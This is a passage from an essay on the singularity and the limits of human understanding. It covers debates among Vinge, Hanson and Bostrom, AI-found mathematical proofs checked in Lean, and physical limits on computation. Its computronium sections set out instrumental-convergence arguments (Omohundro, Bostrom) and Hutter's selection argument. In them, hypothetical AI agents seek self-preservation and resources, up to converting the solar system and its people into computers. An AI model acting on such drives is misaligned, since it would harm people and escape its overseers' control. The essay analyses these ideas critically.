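McGinn overlooked the second row. In quantum superposition, as Vlerick and Boudry describe it, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can ever picture this, but physicists can still describe with equations how such particles behave. Conversely, Aristotle's physics made intuitive sense for centuries and was wrong. A sense of understanding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having a true theory. What makes sense to people can also change. People once found it just as hard to accept that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill.

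This is a good answer to McGinn, though Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge it doesn't show that the mind is open to everything. The answer is less reassuring about superintelligence. Physicists who can't picture superposition still know which measurements their equations refer to. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might not know what any of the symbols referred to, and so would lack even this limited access. And if people had only equations that worked, with no intuitive grasp of why, Vinge could fairly say that they had lost much of what they meant by understanding.

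### Limits on every mind

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that prediction requires only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others, not certainty. Nobody knew for sure who would win the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but there was good evidence that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. By this standard, the future after superintelligence arrives is unpredictable only if people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, which Nielsen considered a ridiculous claim.

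The easiest predictions about a superintelligence come from physics, because physical laws apply to every mind. If relativity rules out signals faster than light, a superintelligence can't send them. People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using elementary facts physicists had known since the 1920s. A smarter mind might have noticed this sooner, but it couldn't have built such a device.

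Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out a logic circuit's output from a description that may be far shorter than the circuit. A short description can specify a circuit with 2²⁰⁰ components. Kurzweil's one-kilogram computer, at 10⁴² calculations a second, would need about 50 billion years to evaluate those components one by one. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen extended the result to quantum computers and thought it would probably hold for more exotic machines too.

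The proof concerns the hardest cases, so a superintelligence might find shortcuts for the cases it cared about. Limits of this kind are also little help in predicting what it would choose to do. Nielsen admitted that they were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economies, which are hard enough to forecast today. But the limits do refute the claim that nothing can be known. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and measure objectively might be achievable after the singularity, but he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of goals that would not be.

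Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligences wanted something people weren't using, large parts of human life might stay as predictable as before. Vinge thought such coexistence was plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates may be possible. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain on Earth.

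### Reasons to try

Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a much stronger claim than it sounds. It means that people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, not merely that they know little about it now. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell whether a given action would help or harm.

That shows what someone has to give up to believe the claim, but not that the claim is false, since planning could be hopeless. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers instead. If the strong claim is only an intuition, as Vinge said it was for him, it is a poor reason to stop others from attempting that analysis.

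Bostrom then listed some things he thought people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space, for example, and if several independent ones competed, people should be able to predict some of their behaviour with economic reasoning. He also thought that a superintelligence's values might determine many details of the future. People will create or become the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence those values, and very advanced technology would then make it possible to reshape the world to match. The future might therefore follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world with as much as possible of whatever its rulers valued. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that.

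He acknowledged that people might know which track they were on without knowing what the result would look like. They might know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would achieve this or imagine how that pleasure would feel. He thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in that sense as people are to goldfish, while people could still predict much of what posthumans would do.

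The prediction from values is less secure than the one from physics. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake, and that it would then keep the values it had. If such mistakes are easy to make, the list of possible tracks becomes very long, and knowing what the makers want helps much less. The participants also disagreed about whether the values would last. Yudkowsky thought that rational goals would replace arbitrary ones as a machine became more intelligent, and gave an 85% chance that this becomes certain at some point, at least for AIs that people could design.

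Yudkowsky had another reason to expect familiar reasoning to fail, which he called the simplicity barrier. People usually imagine the future by taking their own world and changing a few things. But much of human life depends on evolution and accidents of history, and a superintelligence could replace it with something designed from scratch. He proposed that any argument about life after the singularity must make sense to a mind with no human assumptions. This requirement undermines many forecasts, including economic ones if there is only one agent or no scarcity, but the principle that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied meets it.

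Hal Finney argued that people might predict simple things about superintelligences without coming close to understanding them, much as insects do with people. Butterflies avoid collectors without understanding them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people because their instincts serve as a good enough model of the few things about people that affect them.

Finney's argument supports a modest ability to predict more than it supports an ability to understand. Natural selection shaped insects' instincts over many generations, as the insects that got things wrong died, and those instincts fail when people do something new. For example, a cockroach's model of the world doesn't include the fact that somebody designed a bait to poison it.

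### What remained in dispute

Vinge began his replies by restating his position as two claims, which he repeated in the open discussion: superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if progress continued, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. The new wording left out the opaque wall, and Hanson found little in it to object to. He even granted that more advanced technology might allow styles of thought radically different from human ones.

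Hanson thought the central issue was now timing. He believed most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this to happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By the end of the discussion, Hanson had concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhumans would bring big changes.

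The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't by itself establish a threshold. "Less understandable" could be true at every stage of a long decline, even if understanding never stopped. Vinge would still have needed the strong claim, which he kept only as an intuition.

Both sides agreed that people have limited time and memory, but disagreed about what follows. Sullivan and Deutsch argued that a limit doesn't restrict what people can understand if more paper, time or hardware could remove it. Yudkowsky, like Deutsch's critics on LessWrong, thought that a large enough difference in capacity amounts to a difference in kind. An explanation that takes a thousand years to learn might as well not exist for someone alive today. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years.

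People may still be able to understand a longer explanation if someone can summarise it, or if different people can learn different parts and trust one another to have understood them. But if one person has to consider all of it at once, more people or more years won't help.

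## What people have understood of results produced by superhuman machines

Machines now play chess far better than any person, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In both subjects, people can test whether explanation lets them catch up with a machine that has surpassed them. Neither kind of machine is a superintelligence, because each outperforms people at only some tasks. But even these narrow cases bear on the dispute over a threshold, because no explanation would help Vinge's goldfish in any subject.

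### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, so it might have found ideas that no player had had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a search for patterns in these numbers that separate positions involving some idea from positions that don't. The researchers kept a pattern only if it was new, meaning that human games didn't already reflect it, and teachable, meaning that another program could learn it from examples.

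Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions on their own, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions that drew on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The study had only four players, and practice may explain some of their improvement. A player could also learn to find AlphaZero's moves without learning to explain why they are good, which is harder. The most important limit is that the researchers discarded any idea that another program couldn't learn, which probably removed the ones most likely to be beyond people too. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman machine's new ideas, but it couldn't have shown that they can learn all of them.

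### True, checked and understood

A mathematician may know that a theorem is true, check its proof, or understand why it holds. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out that checking and understanding used to go together, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. This began to change in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through more than a thousand cases and prove that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accept the theorem, though few if any have gone through all the cases by hand.

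Software called Lean has now almost completely separated checking a proof from understanding it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step of a proof follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

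Someone still has to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A proof can pass all four even if nobody knows how it works. A written explanation may not help, because it may describe a different argument. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't correspond to the written proof.

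In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen was in awe of an OpenAI proof on a subject he knew well, but complained that the write-up didn't put its new ideas up front and said the Lean version gave him no understanding. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs reach back further for the results they use, with an average citation distance of 111.2, compared with 86.3 in human proofs. They tend to rebuild an argument from its foundations where a person would cite a familiar shortcut. This might make them less intuitive, although readers who know about the tendency can prepare for it.

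### Two results that people absorbed quickly

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and explained the proof in a paper released with the announcement. The model used algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had known for decades but thought far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry.

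Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, explained that people had missed it because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, gamble that Erdős was wrong, try to extend his construction to more general number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Each of these was possible for a person, but apparently nobody had done all four. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), people substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

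The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, was a harder test. *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced the final proof on 18 October 2026 and put it into Lean the next day. The conjecture concerns waves that start spread over a sphere and focus near the centre, where they can become very large. Extreme focusing can't last, so the wave should be better behaved when averaged over time than at its worst moment, and the conjecture specifies by how much.

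Mathematicians measure the wave's size with an exponent p, and a larger p gives tall peaks more weight. In n dimensions, bounding this size at a single moment may require the starting wave to have (n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) extra derivatives of smoothness. Sogge conjectured that averaging over time reduces this requirement by almost 1/p derivatives when p is at least 2n/(n − 1). In three dimensions that threshold is p = 3, where the requirement is 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3 of a derivative and averaging would remove nearly all of it. *The Work of Hong Wang* (2026) explains that the conjecture implies three other central conjectures of the field, including Kakeya's.

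Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, explained the argument to other specialists the following month. Xiangyu Wang had worked on related problems by older methods, and describes the main part of the proof in three steps:

1. Build a conserved quantity from the wave, in a space with extra variables added to the physical ones. Its density, μ, measures the square of the filtered wave.
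2. Solve an equation whose right-hand side is proportional to μ. The equation involves a product of n factors, one of which comes from a fixed background. The other n − 1 make the solution about as deep as μ^(1/(n−1)).
3. Multiply this depth by μ, which gives μ^(n/(n−1)), and add up the result to get an energy. Conservation then limits how much the energy can grow over time.

Since μ is the square of a wave, μ^(n/(n−1)) is the wave raised to the power 2n/(n − 1), the critical value in the conjecture. A reader who follows this knows both that the number is correct and where it comes from. Wang also found a precedent for the mechanism in work by the mathematician Denis Serre.

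Wang is less sure why the method works so well, and offers only "one possible reason". The density squares the waves after adding them, so it reflects how they cancel. Waves of height 1 and −1, for example, give 0 if they are added and then squared, but 2 if they are squared first. Older methods tracked cancellation through a chain of inequalities, each of which could lose some of the information.

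So at least one specialist could explain the proof within weeks, although ChatGPT and Claude helped him. They expanded his explanations of unfamiliar material, related parts of the argument to older methods and edited the text. His account also doesn't make earlier approaches worthless. *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya* (2026) had one of the best results known on one of the implied conjectures until OpenAI's proof overtook it, and it still presents its method as interesting in itself.

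### The Riemann hypothesis

For a short time in November 2026, almost nobody could say how the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note.

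Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Other experts agreed, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously.

The checks finished the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. Buzzard, who helped with the verification, told the Hindustan Times that people knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is" (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026).

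| Date | What people had |
|---|---|
| 20 November | The 17-million-line proof and the note |
| 21 November | Successful machine checks and a 164-page guide by Michael Rubinstein |
| 22 November | A 265-page version of the guide |
| 25 November | Two shorter Lean proofs, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines |
| Early December | An outline in 15 steps and two write-ups of more than 1,000 pages each |

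Alpöge had also written that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that this figure was a joke and admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Two days later his colleague Luke Sernau, working with Claude and others at Anthropic, published the shorter versions.

The shortening matters to the dispute because the proof's length was the most obvious reason to think that nobody could ever understand it. Reading the original at a minute a line, eight hours a day, would take 97 years. The more readable of the new versions would take about twenty months and the compact one about five, though compact code is probably slower to read. In September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had predicted that AI would soon produce proofs that nobody could understand in a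 lifetime, because its training rewards proofs that pass the checker, not proofs that people can read. The first version of the Riemann proof seemed to fit this prediction, but five days later the proof was short enough to read in a lifetime, which shows that a machine's first proof can be much longer than the theorem requires.

Someone could read every line of the proof without understanding it, just as someone could carry out a program's steps by hand without understanding the program. People needed the main ideas, some of which emerged quickly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's outline, which connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, both well-established subjects. A central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very high powers, while other arguments limit their size. For example, a positive whole number divisible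 by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024, so proving that it is smaller would give a contradiction.

Much of the proof remained opaque. Rubinstein's 265-page guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Lean has certified the theorem, so these gaps are in the human account, not in the proof. The two longer write-ups follow the argument step by step, but AI did much of the work on them too, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were starting to understand the proof.

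Mathematicians disagree about how much new thinking Alpöge and Claude's work contains. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but thought that Alpöge and Claude had used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, compared the work to strip-mining, and The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

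Two commentators drew opposite comparisons with games. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, likened Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more moves than any person could. If he is right, people mainly lacked patience and breadth, and should be able to follow the route now that it is known. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared it instead to Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, which suggests that people may have to learn a new way of thinking, as the grandmasters did. Zador, who is not a mathematician, notes that as far as anyone could yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The outline supports him, since it contains no idea that mathematicians can't state.

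WIRED Japan reports in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that the rest is expected to take months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Torres, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told the magazine that the community could probably reduce the proof to a readable account of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

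### Uneven abilities

Skill at proving theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents, which suggests a similar gap between work with checkable answers and more open-ended work.

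If abilities are that uneven, people and these models are hard to place on a single scale. People would still have some advantages over the models, whereas a goldfish has none over a person in abstract thought. This unevenness would support Hanson's objection to Vinge's comparison, but it wouldn't show that people can follow a machine in its strongest subjects. Someone who plans better than a machine may still be unable to follow its algebra. The gap may also close as models improve.

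### Looking inside the models

People can understand a machine's proof without understanding how the machine produced it. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside AI models, partly by labelling neurons, the small units of a network, with the concepts they seem to respond to. But knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how millions of them together arrive at a proof.

Researchers can also label a neuron only with concepts they already have. If a neuron responded to a concept that people lacked, they might describe it as a mixture of familiar concepts or as noise. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the grandmasters examples instead of labels, but that works only for ideas that people can learn from examples.

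### Questions that people asked

There has been a delay in understanding each of these results, but its length has varied widely. Outside experts explained the unit-distance result by the day OpenAI announced it, the local smoothing proof took weeks, and the Riemann proof will take months or years. The number of results may become a bigger problem than the difficulty of any one. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* counts 372 major problems in an earlier OpenAI release, in October. At a month each, one specialist would need 31 years to explain them all. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but machines could meanwhile produce more results. People might then fall behind, understanding a shrinking share of all theorems even though they could understand any given one.

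Mathematicians have started to organise efforts to understand the backlog of AI results. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines OpenAI's proofs for new methods that others could reuse, and OpenAI has given $5 million for workshops and conferences on AI results, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*. Hexagon, a new site for sharing mathematical papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a text they understand.

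People also depend on machines for many of the explanations. Claude helped to find the Riemann proof, shorten it and write the guides to it. In mathematics this is fairly safe, because Lean can check each shortened version, although it can't check whether the guides describe the same argument. Medicine has nothing like Lean, so if a far more capable machine explained why a drug worked, doctors could test whether patients recovered but might have no way to tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes the more general possibility that people could test and use what a machine produces without having the concepts needed to understand it.

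These theorems also test human understanding less than a far more capable mind's results would, because people had posed the questions and knew what the answers would mean decades before a machine found them. Claude learned largely from human writing, so its proof unsurprisingly draws on human mathematics. A much more capable mind might pursue questions that people couldn't state, and nobody could then study its results by starting from a familiar conjecture.

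None of the cases so far includes an idea that people have tried to learn and demonstrably can't, which is some evidence against a threshold near the abilities of today's machines. It is weaker evidence against a more distant threshold, because an idea people could never understand would at first look much like one they hadn't understood yet. For example, on 21 November mathematicians had a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain, and their situation would have been the same if no one were ever going to understand it.

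## The case that rapid growth leads to expanding computronium

Anyone who expects computronium to spread through space is predicting what will happen after the singularity, when minds far more capable than ours may be making the decisions. Such a prediction has to rest on something that those minds could not easily change. Its proponents mostly rely on physical law and on competition for resources. They give different reasons, but most of their arguments fit into one chain:

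1. Growth continues after the singularity.
2. It needs more and more computation.
3. Gains in efficiency run out, because a fixed amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing.
4. Whoever wants more computation then takes more matter and energy, first near the Earth and later around other stars, and turns it into computers.
5. Nothing stops them.

If all five premises are true, computronium expands through space. A singularity in the rate sense guarantees only that growth is fast while it lasts. A singularity in the power sense would produce minds that might be able to rebuild a solar system, but it would not give them a reason to do so. Proponents therefore have to argue for most of the premises separately.

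People can build more computers before efficiency reaches its limit. Hutter observed that computing was already growing both inward, as computers became more efficient, and outward, as people built more of them. He expected expansion to follow whichever direction was easier. The limit on efficiency matters to the argument because once computers reach it, computing can grow only outward.

### How much efficiency is left

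Physics places at least two limits on computers. One concerns the energy they use up, and the other concerns how fast a given amount of matter can compute.

Landauer's principle, from 1961, states that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. The information in an erased bit must therefore move either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

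The principle applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses nothing, because flipping the output recovers the input. According to Seth Lloyd of MIT, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this minimum energy, but Landauer showed that reversible operations need not. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation with reversible operations alone. Landauer's minimum therefore limits ordinary computers, which routinely discard intermediate results, but not every possible computer.

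The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that matter of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd used a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, so it can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

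Lloyd stressed that nobody may ever reach this bound. An ordinary laptop uses only a tiny fraction of its energy for logic, since nearly all of it is in the mass of its particles. If all the energy in a kilogram became radiation in a one-litre box, the box would be at about 600 million degrees. The machine would also have to avoid erasing bits. If it erased one per operation, even using the minimum energy needed at room temperature, it would require about 4,000 times the power of the sun.

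Nvidia's R200, an AI chip from 2026, provides a baseline for estimating how much room is left. At its peak it performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on roughly 2,000 watts, or 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule (Sharma 2026, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*). These operations use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values but are precise enough for much of AI.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that ordinary silicon chips can reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. This estimate counts the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. The paper also estimates that one such operation switches at least 30 transistors. If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's minimum, the operation would use 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The last column below assumes that efficiency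 keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it roughly has since 2000.

| | Operations per joule | Room above the R200 | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| R200 at its peak | 2.5 × 10¹³ | | |
| Best ordinary silicon chip | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 190 times | 20 |
| 30 erasures per operation at Landauer's minimum | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 460,000 times | 51 |

The R200's figure is the manufacturer's peak, and chips achieve less in practice, which leaves more room for improvement. But progress may slow. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the long-run trend is flattening and that further gains will need new devices and materials. Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's minimum because a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that energy to hold its bit reliably, and moving data along wires uses energy too.

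A factor of 460,000 is fewer than 19 doublings. If demand for computation doubled every year, efficiency gains could meet it for less than 19 years, even if engineers could improve chips that quickly. The sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, which is enough for 44 doublings. The efficiency limit is good support for the premise that efficiency gains run out, as long as computers keep erasing information. Reversible computers are the main exception. A one-kilogram machine as fast as the R200 could double its speed 113 times before it reached Lloyd's bound, so inward growth might allow more doublings than a whole star's energy, but only if the machine hardly ever erased anything.

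### Why growth would need more computation

So far, efficiency gains haven't reduced the energy people use for computing. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that when AI companies cut the cost of generating text, customers began to use AI for bulk document processing, live translation and continuous code-writing, which had been too expensive before. By its account, each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. It compares this to Watt's steam engine, which needed less coal for the same work and so made coal worth burning for many more purposes.

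This supports the premise that growth needs more computation, at least for now. It doesn't show that demand is endless, because the new customers already had uses in mind that they couldn't yet afford. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) gave a reason for demand to continue without human customers. He imagined programs that trade their work in a market for the memory and computing time they need to exist. Some earn these by converting "undeveloped parts of the universe" into more computers. Programs that can't earn enough shrink, merge with others or disappear.

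In Moravec's version, robots spread through space until little unclaimed territory is left, and success then depends on making better use of the matter they already hold. Eventually, all activity in the inhabited universe is meaningful computation. *The Age of Robots* describes the result as nature converted into "fine-grained purposeful thought". In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, he imagined that from outside it would look like a warmly glowing sphere of computers with an expanding shell of robots, and that almost nothing would be visible on a human scale.

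Moravec also estimated how many simulated minds the solar system could hold if it were converted into computers. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶ and assumed that every hundred atoms could store one bit, which gives 10⁵⁴ bits. A human mind with a simulated body and surroundings might take 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would take 10²⁴. The solar system could then hold 10³⁰ such cities, far more than there are stars in the visible universe. On these figures, a civilisation could gain a great deal by converting matter if it valued simulated minds, but little otherwise. Moravec's market explains why rivals would keep wanting computation, but he simply assumes that no government or dominant program restrains them.

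Kurzweil expects the same outcome because of a pattern that he sees in history. He divides evolution into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's ways of handling information to create new ones:

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| Biology | DNA |
| Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| Technology | Hardware and software |
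| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human minds joined to machines |
| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space |

Kurzweil writes that the singularity begins with the merger of human intelligence and technology. In the sixth epoch, which follows, he expects intelligence to "saturate the matter and energy in its midst". How fast it spreads depends on whether anything can travel faster than light, which he considers highly speculative but doesn't rule out.

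In a talk published as Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he explained why he thought expansion would follow. He expected growth to continue in waves, both inward and outward. Engineers would first build computers from molecules and then try to use the structures inside atoms, which he thought would be so hard that growth would turn outward. He expected intelligence to saturate the Earth and the solar system in the 22nd century. He added that the spread beyond the solar system would be slow if nothing can travel faster than light.

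Kurzweil clearly explains why a limit on efficiency would push growth outward. He says much less about why anyone would want to keep growing, only that people will want ever-greater horizons, "as is the nature of intelligence and evolution". The earlier epochs are also a poor precedent for saturation, because life, brains and technology all began without converting most of the matter around them, and nearly all of the Earth's mass is still rock and metal.

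### More resources for almost any goal

Bostrom tried to predict expansion without assuming that intelligence naturally spreads. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, he wrote that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, with probes leaving in every direction at similar speeds, a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This expansion should be noticeable however weird the civilisation's thoughts, so he rejected Vinge's idea that people see no aliens because advanced civilisations become too weird to interact with.

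The volume inside such a wave would grow with the cube of time. At half the speed of light, the wave would reach 50 light years from home after a century and 500 after a millennium, when it would enclose a thousand times the volume. In the long run, though, the amount of matter inside it would fall far behind any quantity that keeps doubling at regular intervals.

Bostrom's idea of tracks implies that what the colonists built would depend on what they valued. If they valued pleasure, the best arrangement of matter might well be a computer, but if they valued park benches, they would mostly build benches. His wave argument supports the claim that a superintelligence would take matter from space and that nothing would stop it, but this leads to computronium only if computers are the best way to realise the winning values.

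The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the more general reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. He argued that, without careful design, even a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would try to acquire resources, because more computing power would help it play better.

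Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that superintelligent agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring matter, because it could use the extra for defences or backup copies. In his 2014 book, a hypothetical machine that has to make a fixed number of paperclips keeps building computers to reduce the chance that it has miscounted. Another, whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computronium.

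Alpöge and Claude needed nothing like that for their proof of the hypothesis, which passed Lean's checks in November 2026. Unlike them, Bostrom's machine cares only about the answer, so it would have no reason not to use a planet to make a correct answer very slightly more certain. People who want a proof also want other things, so they stop when more checking isn't worth the trouble.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments make it much easier to believe that a powerful agent would need more computation and take matter to get it, because they don't depend on guessing the agent's goals. But for most goals, computation is only a means. Once an agent can plan well enough, it may do better to use the next tonne of matter for the goal itself. The park-bench maker would want some computers to plan its expansion, but a universe made entirely of computronium would contain no benches. The arguments therefore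 support expansion more strongly than computronium, except where the goal is itself a kind of computation, such as running as many minds as possible.

### Selection for those who expand

Hutter argues that software minds competing for limited computing resources would soon use up any supply, even if most minds had goals that they could satisfy with a small amount of matter. The minds that want more resources would tend to get them. They would then spread while the others died out, until most of the remaining minds were ones that compete for resources.

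A few minds would be enough to start the process. Suppose one part in a million of a society's resources belongs to minds that expand their holdings by 10% a year, and everyone else keeps what they have. If there is unclaimed matter to expand into, the expanders will own as much as everyone else combined after about 145 years. This happens whatever the majority wants, unless the majority acts to prevent it.

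Hutter's selection argument supports nearly every step from rapid growth to expanding computronium. It explains why growth would continue, why it would require computation, since software minds compete for computing power, and why those minds would use any matter they could reach. Hutter expected outward growth to endanger people, who would be competing with more intelligent rivals for the same matter. People might flee for a while, but the expansion could eventually approach the speed of light and overtake them.

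Hutter allows for exceptions to the claim that nothing stops the process. A single world government might prevent violent competition, though perhaps with severe losses of freedom and privacy, or a virtual world might contain only one mind from the start. Without rivals, this kind of selection would not occur. Hutter sets these cases aside and considers only worlds shaped by evolution.

Hanson applied selection to space colonization in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). If nothing travels faster than light, the colonists at the edge of an expansion are the descendants of those who travelled fastest and wasted least time on the way. Anyone who preferred to stop and develop a star system would fall behind. Hanson used this to predict how long colonists would stay at each stop, how many ships they would send out and how fast the ships would fly, without knowing anything about the colonists'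 culture.

Selection of this kind makes expansion hard to stop, because the colonists at the frontier are those least inclined to stop and nobody behind can catch them. But it favors speed rather than computation, and Hanson's model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources, which is nearly the opposite of space filled with computronium. For computronium to fill that space, slower settlers would have to follow the frontier and develop what the first colonists left behind.

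### Computers around stars

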